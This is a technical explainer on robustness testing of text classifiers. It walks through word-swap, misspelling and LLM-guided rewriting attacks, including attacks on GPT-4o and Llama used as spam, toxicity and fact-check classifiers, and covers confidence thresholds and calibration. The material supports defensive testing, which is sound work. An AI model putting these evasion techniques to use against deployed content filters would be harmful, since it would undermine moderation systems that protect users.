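| cute | 0.62 | Passes | 0.76 |
| quaint | 0.54 | Passes | 0.57 |
| pretty | 0.46 | Fails, because it is below 0.5 | Not sent |

The sentence is too short for TextAttack's sentence filter, so the program sends all three remaining versions to the classifier. None flips the prediction, so the program keeps "quaint", which lowered the positive score the most, and moves on to "clever".

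Two candidate replacements for "clever" pass the filters. "Smart" has a similarity of 0.81 and gives a positive score of 0.55, so the prediction stays positive. "Shrewd" has a similarity of 0.63 and gives a positive score of 0.29. With two classes, the negative score is 0.71, so the prediction flips to negative and the search stops.

The result, "A quaint film with a shrewd script", is fainter praise than the seed, but most readers would probably still call it positive. The confidence of 0.71 is also above the threshold of 0.65 that Lippmann and colleagues use.

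The search took 13 queries: one for the seed, seven for the deletions, three for "charming" and two for "clever". A real run usually takes more, since each word can have up to 50 candidates. With the stricter cut-off of 0.7, "cute", "quaint" and "shrewd" would have failed the word filter, and the program would probably have found nothing.

Morris and colleagues show TextFooler replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor", which changed BERT's prediction from positive with 99 percent confidence to negative with 100 percent.

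### Misspelling words with DeepWordBug

DeepWordBug, the method of Gao and colleagues, also begins by ranking the words (or the characters, if the classifier reads those), but it misspells the top-ranked words instead of replacing them. The simplest of its four ways to score a word is to swap it for a placeholder that means "unknown word" and see how far the classifier's score falls. Two others use only part of the text. For the i-th word of a text with n words,

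head(i) = F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

tail(i) = F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

where F is the classifier's score. In the sentence "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score of "favorite" compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my". The tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". The fourth method adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

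The program then edits each top-ranked word in one of four ways: swapping two neighbouring letters ("Team" becomes "Taem"), replacing a letter ("Texm"), deleting one ("Tem") or inserting one ("Tezam"). A cap limits the total edit distance, which counts a swap as two edits and the others as one. In the original algorithm, the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, because the program queries the classifier to rank the words and then edits until it reaches the cap. TextAttack's recipe works through the ranked words with the same search method as its TextFooler recipe.

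Misspellings were very effective against the word-based models of 2018, which had a fixed vocabulary and treated any other word as "unknown". A single wrong letter could turn an important word into an unknown one. Gao and colleagues tested a recurrent network on eight datasets with a cap of 30. Using the tail score, DeepWordBug reduced the network's accuracy by an average of 68 percent of its original value, while misspelling random words reduced it by only 7 percent. The type of letter edit mattered little. A character-based network did better, but its accuracy still fell by nearly 49 percent with the best scoring method.

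BERT splits a misspelling it doesn't recognize into shorter pieces that it knows, but these pieces often carry little of the original word's meaning. When Morris and colleagues ran the TextAttack recipes against BERT, DeepWordBug succeeded on 78.2 percent of one-sentence film reviews and 60.7 percent of news items, while TextFooler succeeded on 88.7 and 79.5 percent.

A misspelling usually keeps the true label, since readers can easily work out the intended word. But the label can change when the edit produces another real word. For instance, inserting a "t" turns "immoral" into "immortal", which could make a hostile review sound like praise. Gao and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words. That estimate is too optimistic for short words, many of which have several real words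 one letter away. The cap of 30 edits can also be too loose for short texts. It is enough to misspell every word in a 15-word message, so a tester working with short messages should lower it.

*FireBERT* (2020) describes misspelling attacks as easily thwarted by preprocessing, which could mean correcting the spelling before classification. If the deployed system does this, the tester should run altered texts through the corrector too, or the search may report errors that users would never encounter. If the system has no corrector, these errors deserve attention because ordinary users often make typing mistakes.

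### Rewriting whole texts with a language model

TextFooler and DeepWordBug keep a text's structure, but a language model rewriting the text can also change its sentence structure, order of ideas and tone. *From Insight to Exploit* tests two versions of this approach on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Both models were used to detect spam, hateful or offensive tweets, toxic comments and false political claims, and returned only a label.

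In the fuller version, one call to a language model proposes a reason for the classifier's answer, a second turns the reason into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. Another call scores the rewrite's similarity to the seed from 1 to 10. The rewrite succeeds if the prediction flips and the similarity score reaches a threshold, which was 7 with GPT-4o as the checker and 6 with Llama. If it fails, the program feeds the result back and tries again, for up to eight rounds. The simpler version skips the first two calls and tells the rewriting model only whether its last attempt flipped the prediction and passed the similarity check.

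For comparison, the researchers ran PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases the text without first examining the classifier's answer. They switched off PromptAttack's limits on how far a text could change. The table gives attack success rates on GPT-4o, in percent.

| Task | Fuller guided version | Simpler guided version | Unguided edits |
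|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5 | 25.3 | 1.0 |
| Other spam | 47.4 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| False political claims | 65.5 | 63.1 | 1.2 |

Unguided edits flipped the classifier's prediction for about 1 percent of texts or fewer, while the fuller guided version flipped it for between 47 and 97 percent. The samples were small (300 texts for one of the spam tasks and 100 for each of the others), but the gap is too large to be chance. The guided versions aimed each rewrite at the likely reasons for the classifier's prediction and had much more freedom to change the text. Repeated feedback is probably not the main cause of the gap, because many rewrites succeeded on the first attempt. The comparison does not show how TextFooler would do with access to GPT-4o's scores.

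Many of these flips may not be errors. The researchers noticed what they call "neutralizing effects" in the outputs, meaning that rewritten toxic comments and hateful tweets were often less aggressive than the originals. A reader might reasonably label some of them harmless. The success rate was highest on hateful and offensive tweets, one of the tasks where the true label is most in doubt. The same can happen with false claims. In one example, a false statement that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became a statement that he "supported" it, which could be true.

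The similarity checker did not reliably catch such changes. Many of the simpler version's outputs on Llama-3-70B were short fragments of the original, yet Llama still gave them high similarity scores. The researchers recommend GPT-4o as the checker instead, but it was also the checker for the success rates in the table, so switching to it does not remove the doubt about milder rewrites.

Altered texts that fooled GPT-4o also fooled classifiers not used in the search 68 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the task. The researchers see this as a strength of the method, but it could equally be a sign that some rewrites changed the true label.

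Bethany and colleagues tested a similar method in 2026 and found lower success rates. They attacked four systems that look up evidence for a claim and return only "true" or "false". One model rewrites the claim, and another revises the rewriting instructions after each failure, with a limit of ten queries per claim. Each rewrite must meet a similarity threshold and pass separate checks that its central assertion is unchanged and that it reads well. The method succeeded on 20 to 40 percent of claims against the three systems built on modern language models, and on 97 percent against an older system with a fixed keyword search.

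The stricter checks may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but their targets also differed. A rewritten claim can mislead an evidence-based system by making it retrieve the wrong documents, even if it would have judged the right ones correctly. When Bethany and colleagues removed the agent that uses feedback to revise the instructions, rewriting still succeeded on 15 to 36 percent of claims against the modern systems. This fits the finding in *From Insight to Exploit* that many first attempts work, and suggests that a tester on a tight budget can skip most of the feedback rounds.

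GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are only a rough guide to models in use at the end of 2026. A tester should measure the success rate on the actual target with a few dozen seeds before running a large search.

### What each method finds and costs

TextFooler is good at finding words that mislead the classifier. It is less likely to find problems with word order, tone or sentence structure. DeepWordBug shows whether the classifier can handle misspelled words, but many of the errors it finds will be caused by misspelling. Rewriting the text can expose a wider range of failures. These are harder to explain because a rewrite may change every sentence at once.

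A higher attack success rate does not always mean more high-confidence errors, so running both TextFooler and DeepWordBug is worthwhile when the budget allows. On film reviews, the appendix to *Illuminating Blind Spots* reports a success rate against BERT of 88.5 percent for TextFooler and 59.4 percent for DeepWordBug. Lippmann and colleagues nevertheless counted fairly similar numbers of high-confidence errors, 1,882 for TextFooler and 1,682 for DeepWordBug. On the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, DeepWordBug again had the lower success rate (77.5 percent against 87.4) but produced more high-confidence errors (2,597 against 1,923).

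The average number of queries per text varies widely between experiments. In the same appendix, TextFooler needed about 50 queries for texts of just under 40 words, compared with the 185 already mentioned for film reviews of 230 words. DeepWordBug needed between 35 and 57 for the shorter texts and 199 for the reviews. In Jin and colleagues' experiments against BERT, TextFooler needed far more. It averaged 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Different implementations and settings may explain some of the difference. Timing a small trial run is safer than relying on either set of averages.

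Even a thousand queries per text may cost very little if the classifier runs on the tester's own computer. If a paid service charged a tenth of a cent per query, however, searching 1,000 film reviews with TextFooler would cost about $185 at the lower estimate and $1,134 at the higher one. Paid services may also limit how many queries a user can send.

Rewriting needs far fewer queries to the target but spends money on other calls to a language model. In *From Insight to Exploit*, the fuller version cost an average of $0.070 per text on GPT-4o and the simpler one $0.015. The simpler version gives more flips for the money. If these averages apply to every task, a successful rewrite of a spam text message cost about 6 cents with the simpler version and 14 cents with the fuller one. For toxic comments, where the success rates were equal, the costs were 2 cents and just over 9 cents. These figures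 exclude the cost of checking the true label, which could easily be higher than either version's cost if people do the checking.

| | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | Guided rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Individual words | Letters within words | Any part of the text |
| What the classifier must return | Scores | Scores | Labels are enough |
| Errors it is suited to finding | Misleading words and unusual synonyms | Failures on misspelled words | Failures on new phrasing, tone or structure |
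| Main threat to the true label | Poor synonyms | Accidental real words, or too many typos | Milder, shortened or factually changed texts |
| Typical cost per text | About 50 to 200 queries, but over 1,000 in some tests | About 35 to 200 queries | $0.015 to $0.070 on GPT-4o |

TextFooler and DeepWordBug are good first choices for a small classifier that returns scores because they take little compute and the errors they find are fairly easy to interpret. Rewriting is a better choice when the target is a large language model or returns only labels. It makes the cause of an error harder to identify, but a tester can narrow it down by restoring parts of the seed one at a time and querying the classifier after each change. If restoring one sentence brings back the correct answer, that sentence is a good place to look for the cause.

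## Finding errors that are confident, not only wrong

Most attacks, including TextFooler, stop as soon as the prediction flips, so the final text is often only just past the decision boundary. If several replacements flip the prediction at the same step, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, even if another would give a more confident error.

When Lippmann and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 12,500 IMDB film reviews, about 17 percent of BERT's errors had a confidence of 0.65 or more. They do not report this share, but it can be calculated from their tables. Accuracy under attack was 10.18 percent, so BERT got about 11,200 reviews wrong, and they counted 1,882 errors at or above that confidence. BERT had misclassified about 645 of the reviews before the attack, but leaving those out of the total would raise the share by only a point or so.

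The same calculation is less reliable for their other results. The attack success rate should equal the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. For the film reviews, that gives 89.3 percent, close to the reported 88.46 percent. For MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not mean the same thing, the accuracies imply 88.1 percent, but the reported rate is 71.83 percent. The 952 high-confidence errors on MRPC make up about 61 or 72 percent of all errors, depending on which figure is right. The success rates for DeepWordBug against BERT are also inconsistent with the accuracies.

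Even with that uncertainty, the share on MRPC is far higher than on IMDB, possibly because its texts are shorter. The sentence pairs average about 39 words and the film reviews 230, and one swap can change the score a lot in a short text. Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021), in *ReinforceBug*, found a similar pattern when they ran TextFooler on four test sets. Average confidence in the wrong class was 79 percent for tweets, which averaged 15 words, and between 59 and 66 percent for emails, reviews and comments that averaged 70 words or more. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked one-sentence film reviews with another word-swapping method, and the classifier's average confidence on the altered texts was 86 percent. The classifiers and tasks differed too, so length may not be the whole explanation. Still, many first flips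 on short messages may already be confident, while most on long reviews will probably be weak.

### Searching past the first flip

To find confident errors, an attack can keep editing until the wrong class's score reaches the threshold τ. By default, an attack in TextAttack succeeds once the correct class no longer has the highest score, but the `target_max_score` option requires the correct class's score to fall below a chosen value. For a classifier with two classes, setting this value to 0.35 finds errors where the wrong class's score is above 0.65, and setting it to 0.1 finds errors where that score is above 0.9.

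The option does not work properly with more than two classes, because the code checks only the correct class's score. Suppose a news classifier gives the correct topic 0.30 and the other three 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The correct topic's score is below 0.35, so the program would report a success even though the prediction is still right. A tester with three or more classes should write a short goal function that requires a wrong class's score to reach τ.

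In the previous section's worked example, the search ended with "A quaint film with a shrewd script" and a negative score of 0.71, which meets a threshold of 0.65. To meet a threshold of 0.9, the program would also have to replace "script" and then perhaps "film", which could leave four of the seven words different from the seed.

Sabir and colleagues built a confidence threshold into the search. Their program learns by trial and error which edits work across a collection of texts, and it stops editing a text once the score passes the threshold. The table compares the program with TextFooler on texts the program did not learn from.

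| Texts | TextFooler: confidence in wrong class | TextFooler: words changed | ReinforceBug: confidence in wrong class | ReinforceBug: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 61.2% | 8.1% | 66.3% | 10.4% |
| Tweets | 79.2% | 9.2% | 81.8% | 13.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 58.9% | 4.0% | 61.2% | 5.8% |
| Online comments | 65.8% | 7.9% | 70.4% | 10.5% |

ReinforceBug gained between two and five points of confidence and changed between 28 and 46 percent more words. It differs in more than its threshold, since it also misspells words, adds words and rewrites numbers and dates. Its altered texts also scored higher than TextFooler's on sentence similarity in all four sets, so changing more words does not necessarily lower an automatic similarity score.

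Label-only attacks that restore original words to a heavily altered text have the same trade-off in reverse. According to the analysis in *HQA-Attack* (2024), each restoration makes the text more similar to the seed but also moves it closer to the decision boundary. A tester who wants confident errors should therefore save the intermediate versions, because the final one is likely to be among the least confident.

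Attacks on images can raise the score for the wrong class somewhat beyond what an error requires while adding little distortion. *DNNShield* (2022) shows an altered picture whose score for the wrong class is nearly three times as far above average as that of a minimally altered one, with the extra distortion still invisible. Beyond that point, the distortion grew quickly. Readers can see every changed word in a text, as *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) points out, so text attacks can't use invisible edits of this kind.

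Each extra edit could also change the true label. In a hypothetical case where each swap has an independent 3 percent chance of doing so, ten swaps would change the label of 26 percent of texts, and fifteen would change 37 percent. The risk remains even when people choose the words. In the same 2021 experiment, only 58 percent of the texts that people had edited to flip a classifier kept their original sentiment.

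A sensible compromise is to run the ordinary attack first and keep every flip whose confidence already reaches τ. The tester can then continue the search only on the weaker flips, recording the confidence and the number of changed words after each edit. From this record, the tester can see how many changed words each gain in confidence required and discard texts that needed too many.

The kind of edit may also affect how confident the errors are. *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that word-level changes caused the most high-confidence errors in reading-comprehension models that had trained on altered examples. But the DeepWordBug results on question answering in the previous section suggest the opposite, so this finding doesn't justify skipping misspellings. The original DeepWordBug also keeps editing up to a fixed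 cap instead of stopping when the predicted label first changes. Gao and colleagues found that on every dataset, at least half of its altered texts had a wrong-class probability 0.2 or more above a random guess, which means at least 0.7 with two classes.

Confident errors also deserve a separate search because they are harder to catch afterwards. *ADDMU* (2022) calls altered texts that produce such errors "far-boundary" adversarial examples, and reports that earlier detectors performed poorly on them.

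### Choosing the threshold

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave no reason for choosing the 0.65 threshold that later studies adopted. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, call it arbitrary.

With two classes, a score of 0.65 means odds of less than two to one, which few people would call confident. The same score shows more confidence when there are ten classes, where a random guess would get 0.1.

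A low threshold can also reward the wrong kind of search. Maurer and Bennette reran Bansal and Weld's search, which tries to cover the whole pool, and compared it with a crude rule that labels the least confident predictions above 0.65 first. The crude rule found more errors, and it even scored higher on Bansal and Weld's own measure on all four datasets. Counting errors above 0.65 favors the searches that stay closest to that threshold.

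Classifiers also differ in the scores at which they are most overconfident. Maurer and Bennette found that overconfidence was worst at fairly low scores on two datasets of short sentences about films, but at high scores on Amazon book reviews and on pictures of cats and dogs. Both kinds of classifier could have the same number of errors at a threshold of 0.65. Reporting the number at 0.65, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 lets a reader tell them apart, and the scores needed to do this are already available.

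If the report gives only a single figure, the best confidence threshold is usually the one above which the deployed system acts without human review. If a firm sends every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a reviewer, the reviewer has a good chance of catching an error made at 0.7, but nobody will check one made at 0.95. The tester should set the threshold before running the search, because it is easy to find a flattering one afterwards.

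### Comparing errors with what the scores predict

If a classifier labels 100 texts with a confidence of 0.9 each and its scores are accurate, it should be wrong on about 10 of them, so finding 10 errors there adds no information beyond the scores.

Maurer and Bennette therefore proposed the standardized discovery ratio, adapted from a measure in medicine that compares the deaths among a group of patients with the number their initial risk would predict. For a set Q of labelled texts,

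SDR = (number of errors in Q) / Σ (1 − confidence(x)),

where the sum runs over every text x in Q. In the example above the scores predict 10 errors, so 30 errors would give a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means the search found as many errors as the scores predict, and a ratio below 1 means it found fewer.

The largest possible ratio depends on the confidence, which makes comparisons between different score ranges tricky.

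| Confidence of every text | Errors predicted per 100 texts | Ratio if every text is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35 | 2.9 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 |

At very high confidence, a single error can make the ratio of actual to expected errors large. If a classifier assigns 0.99 confidence to each of ten texts, the expected number of errors is 0.1, so one mistake gives a ratio of 10. A classifier with accurate scores would still make at least one mistake in such a set almost 10 percent of the time, so a report should give the number of errors next to the ratio.

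When the ratio is applied to altered texts, Q must include those the classifier got right. If the tester keeps only errors made with 0.9 confidence, the ratio is 10 however good the classifier is. Including the correctly classified texts does not fully solve the problem, because an attack tries many versions of a text and picks the most damaging one, and confidence need not match accuracy on texts chosen that way. The ratio is more meaningful for unaltered texts, or for a fixed edit that the tester applies to every suitable seed, such as replacing "sad" with "dejected" wherever it occurs.

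Maurer and Bennette also designed a search that uses no threshold. It rewards an error at confidence c with log(1/(1 − c)), which is about 4.6 at 0.99 and 1.05 at 0.65 (using natural logarithms). To encourage variety, it penalizes leaving parts of the pool far from any known error. On the cat and dog pictures, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the bandit search by Lakkaraju and colleagues. On the two sets of film sentences, where most of the overconfidence lay just above 0.65, all the searches did about equally well.

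### Calibration, and how rescaling changes the count

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p should be correct.

Many classifiers compute their scores by converting a raw number for each class, called a logit, into a probability. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number T, the temperature, makes the scores more extreme if T is below 1 and more even if T is above 1. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does every prediction. For two classes, a confidence of p becomes

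p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

Changing the temperature T changes which errors count as high-confidence, but not which errors the classifier makes. Suppose the threshold is 0.65. An error with a confidence of 0.60 rises to 0.69 with T = 0.5, so it now counts. An error with a confidence of 0.90 drops to 0.63 with T = 4 and no longer counts.

Raina and colleagues rescaled a film-review classifier's confidence scores, sharpening them in one version and flattening them in another, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 88.96 percent. Its average confidence on altered texts was 86 percent originally, 99.95 percent in the sharpened version and almost exactly 50 percent in the flattened one. At a threshold of 0.65, nearly all of the sharpened version's errors would count as confident, and practically none of the flattened version's would. A developer could therefore cut the number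 of reported blind-spot errors to almost zero by flattening the scores, without fixing any errors. A fall in the count after retraining may also partly reflect lower scores.

Extreme scores also make the search harder. When nearly every score is close to 1, deleting or replacing a word hardly changes it, so the program cannot identify which edits help. TextFooler cut the original classifier's accuracy to 17.8 percent but the sharpened version's only to 54.4 percent, although the two make identical predictions on every text. Raina and colleagues then chose a new temperature using labelled, unaltered reviews and ran the attack on the rescaled scores. The resulting texts lowered the sharpened classifier's accuracy to 17.8 percent as well.

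This can happen by accident. Raina and colleagues found that gradient normalisation, a step in some training methods, produced classifiers with an average confidence above 99.9 percent. These appeared two to three times as robust as the ordinary version until calibration removed most of the difference. A tester who sees scores very close to 1 should rescale them before the search, then take the final confidence from the classifier's original scores. Rescaling works with black-box access because the formula above needs only the returned scores. It fails if the service rounds them to 1.00, which removes the small differences the search needs.

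For a deployed system, it is best to report the original scores, because the firm's software acts on them. To compare two classifiers, it is fairer to calibrate both on the same labelled texts and give the counts before and after calibration.

A well-calibrated classifier can still have blind spots. Lippmann and colleagues write that a model with blind spots is poorly calibrated, but that holds only inside the blind spot. If 50 of 1,000 predictions made at a confidence of 0.95 are wrong, the classifier is perfectly calibrated at that score. Yet all 50 errors could be on messages that use an uncommon word for sadness, and the classifier might get every such message wrong. A calibration check averages over all texts with the same score, so it can miss a small group for which the confidence is far too high.

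### When the classifier is a large language model

A language model used as a text classifier outputs words, so the tester has to decide what to treat as its confidence, and there are three common choices.

**Token probabilities** come closest to an ordinary confidence score. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and some services return these numbers. If "positive" gets 0.60 and "negative" gets 0.20, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, dividing 0.60 by the two labels' total of 0.80 gives a confidence of 0.75, which TextFooler can use directly.

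Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, tested how well token probabilities reveal errors. They gave four models about 12,000 multiple-choice exam questions and used the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ to measure how evenly each model spread its probability when it answered. They calculated the chance that a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The result was 0.77 for the largest model, Qwen 72B, but 0.58 for Phi-4 and 0.52 for a Mistral model. It was generally higher on questions that needed knowledge than on those that needed extensive reasoning. At high certainty, all four models were right much less often than their probabilities implied. Exam questions are not text classification, but the differences between models are a good reason to test the target classifier's scores before trusting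 them.

**Stated confidence** is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is, and getting it requires no special access. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler to use this number in place of a class probability. The adapted attack can alter the user's text, the system prompt containing the instructions, or the worked examples. A tester looking for blind spots should alter only the text to be classified, since changing the instructions could change what the classes mean. If the model answers only in round numbers, most single-word edits will appear to have no effect, and the search will work poorly, as it does when scores are clustered near 1.

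Sychev and colleagues also had a second, large model rate how difficult each question was, and its ratings predicted errors no better than chance, at 0.49. This result concerns ratings of the questions, so it does not show that a model's statements about its own answers are equally useless.

**Agreement over samples** means asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and taking the share that give the most common label. If nine out of ten answers are "negative", the confidence is 0.9. This works with label-only access, but at ten samples per query, the 185 queries that TextFooler needed for an average film review become 1,850.

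Estimating confidence from the share of repeated samples that agree can also produce false discoveries. If a model gives the wrong label to an altered text 70 percent of the time, there is about a 15 percent chance that at least nine of ten samples will give that label. A search that tries dozens of versions will probably find one that reaches 0.9 by luck. The tester should draw a fresh set of samples for the chosen version and record only the confidence from those.

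A few hundred labelled, unaltered texts are enough for a first check of the discovery ratio, whatever the source of the score. The ratio is above 6 for the empathy labels described in the first section, most of which were wrong even at a confidence of 0.9 or more. When scores are that poor, counting errors above 0.9 does little to identify which texts are special, and it is better to fix or replace the confidence measure before searching for blind spots.

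### Ranking unaltered texts by how easily they flip

Perturbations can also point to errors on unaltered texts. Bennette and colleagues reason that a high-confidence prediction should be hard to overturn. If a small change flips it, the classifier may have relied on a fragile clue, so the original prediction is worth checking.

They call their measure the generalized adversarial distance:

GAD(x) = d(x, x′) − F(c).

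Here x′ is an altered version of x that flips the prediction, d is the average change per feature, c is the classifier's confidence on x, and F(c) is the change typically needed to flip items with that confidence. F is a smooth curve, fitted after altering every item in the pool until its prediction flips. A strongly negative distance means that the prediction flipped with far less change than is typical for its confidence. People label the items with the lowest distances first.

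For example, suppose reviews classified as positive at 0.95 usually flip after 8 percent of their words are changed. A review that flips after only 2 percent are changed has a distance of −6 points and goes near the top of the list. You don't need true labels until someone reads the review.

Bennette and colleagues trained a stand-in for each classifier and used its gradients to alter an item in small steps until the real classifier changed its answer. They tested the method on three datasets: speech sounds, yeast proteins, and sentences about films. For each, they biased the training data to create blind spots. In each search, they could label 50 items from a random pool of 250, all of which the classifier had labeled with a confidence above 0.65. They repeated this 100 times.

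On the speech sounds, adversarial distance quickly reached a discovery ratio of about 2 and stayed there, while most rivals hovered around 1. Maurer and Bennette's search also reached 2, but only after finding enough errors to learn from. On the yeast data, every search had a ratio above 1 and adversarial distance had the highest, although its lead shrank as it labelled more items. On the film sentences, the text dataset where the rival searches found fewer errors than the scores predicted, adversarial distance had a ratio close to 1. Adversarial distance consistently found more errors than its rivals relative to the number the scores predicted, though it did not always find the most errors overall.

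These results are weaker evidence about text than the use of film sentences might suggest. Bennette and colleagues chose all three datasets because their features were numerical. They had reduced each film sentence to ten numbers calculated from its word counts, and the attack changed those numbers, so the altered version might not correspond to any actual sentence. They also expect their way of imitating the classifier to work less well as the number of features grows, and suggest using an attack designed for the type of data instead.

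For text, that could mean running TextFooler on every item in the pool and measuring the share of words it changes. This would take many queries, about 185,000 for 1,000 film reviews on the lower estimate in the previous section. A tester would also have to remove edits that change the true label before calculating the distances. Otherwise, a short review whose prediction correctly flips when "good" becomes "bad" would get a suspiciously low distance.

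The method has one advantage over an ordinary perturbation search. The texts at the top of its list are unaltered, so a person who labels one can see whether the classifier is wrong without checking whether an edit changed the true label. The flipped versions produced during the search may also be blind-spot errors, and a tester can check the ones the classifier labels confidently, since the queries have already been run.

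## How often perturbed texts keep their true label

A confident flip is an error only if the altered text still belongs to its seed's class. Several groups of researchers have asked people to check this, and their results differ widely. For TextFooler, the results of one study imply that about 86 percent of altered texts are acceptable, and those of another imply that only about 4 percent are. Most of the gap arises because some researchers asked what class a text belongs to and others asked whether it still meant the same thing. Nearly all the evidence dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns word swaps, so it is a better guide to TextFooler and similar attacks than to rewriting by the language models of 2026.

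### Asking readers for the class

The most direct test is to show people an altered text without its seed and ask them to classify it. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) did this with 378 adults. Most earlier checks were much smaller, and the one in the original TextFooler paper used two people. The researchers ran nine word-swapping attacks from TextAttack against sentiment classifiers for film and Yelp reviews, using only texts of up to 50 words. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative, in mixed order.

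Participants gave the dataset's label to 71.86 percent of the altered texts and 88.78 percent of the unaltered ones. The comparison matters because people disagreed with the dataset on 11 percent of texts that nobody had touched, whether through careless reading, ambiguous wording or wrong labels. A rough correction is possible. Suppose that a fraction q of the altered texts really has the opposite label, and that people read altered texts as reliably as unaltered ones. Then

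0.8878 (1 − q) + 0.1122 q = 0.7186,

which gives q ≈ 0.22. So the attacks changed the true label of about 22 percent of texts, somewhat less than the raw 28 percent suggests.

The average hides large differences between attacks. The table shows seven of the nine.

| Attack | Where it finds new words | Given the original label (%) | Meaning kept (average, 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Word embedding | 87.5 | 2.58 |
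| TextFooler | Word embedding | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| FGA | Word embedding | 84.2 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | Dictionary of synonyms | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4 | 1.7 |
| BAE | Language model | 55.4 | 1.7 |

The same correction puts the share of changed labels at about 4 percent for TextFooler and 43 percent for BAE. BAE hides a word and uses a language model to fill the gap, where an opposite often fits as well as a synonym. In one case it changed "rotten pulp" to "fresh pulp". Participants also found altered texts less clear than unaltered ones, so some of the mismatches may be guesses about confusing sentences. Either way, BAE's score of 55.4 percent is close to the 50 percent that guessing would give, so BAE is a poor choice for testers who want to rely on the seeds' labels.

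In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) found lower figures for sentiment. They ran twelve attacks on three sentiment and three abusive-comment datasets and collected 1.5 million altered texts that had each flipped the prediction of one of three classifiers. Mechanical Turk workers then rated 5,581 of the texts from 1 to 5 for sentiment or toxicity, with five workers per text. For the two-class datasets, the researchers counted a label as kept if the median rating fell on the original label's side of 3.

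By that rule, 67.6 percent of the texts kept their labels, ranging from 61.1 to 73.9 percent for individual attacks. The rate varied more by task than by attack. It was between 80.7 and 81.3 percent on the abuse datasets and between 48.3 and 52.4 percent on the sentiment datasets. Under TextFooler, 43 percent of short film-review texts and 41 percent of IMDB texts kept their labels, about half the rate Dyrmishi and colleagues found.

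The scoring rule probably explains much of this difference. A median of exactly 3 counts as a lost label even when "neutral" is not one of the classes, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues made people choose between positive and negative. If five workers chose ratings at random, their median would fall on the correct side of 3 about 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a forced choice between two classes, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

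Asthana and colleagues also give no figures for unaltered texts, but results from two of their other attacks suggest that many would have failed the test too. DeepWordBug only misspells words, yet just 58 percent of its short film-review texts kept their labels. With VIPER, which replaces characters with similar-looking ones, 54 percent of texts kept their labels on the same dataset and 35 percent on IMDB. Odd-looking letters are unlikely to have changed the verdict of most of those reviews. The workers more likely found the texts hard to read or rated them neutral.

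Still, TextFooler scored 15 points below DeepWordBug on the short texts and 39 points below it on IMDB, where the samples were smaller. Its word swaps therefore probably do change some texts' true labels. For a two-class sentiment task with short texts, the 85.9 percent from Dyrmishi and colleagues is the better estimate, because they used the right classes and had a control group. A tester should be less confident about longer texts.

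### Asking whether the meaning survived

In 2020, Morris and colleagues applied a stricter test, whether altered texts kept their original meaning. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful altered texts and showed each one next to its seed, with the differences highlighted. Ten workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both well below the minimum average of 4 ("agree") that the researchers proposed as the standard. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

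The researchers then looked for settings that would meet the standard. They asked workers about pairs of words with different similarity scores, and raised the minimum score for a swap from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. Using this minimum, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity and had workers rate 100 from each. With a minimum sentence similarity of 0.98, workers on average agreed that the texts had kept their meaning. The researchers also added LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to reject any swap that introduced an error.

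| Dataset | Attack success, original settings (%) | Attack success, tightened settings (%) | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5 | 7.2 | No ratings | No ratings |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1 | 14.8 | No ratings | No ratings |

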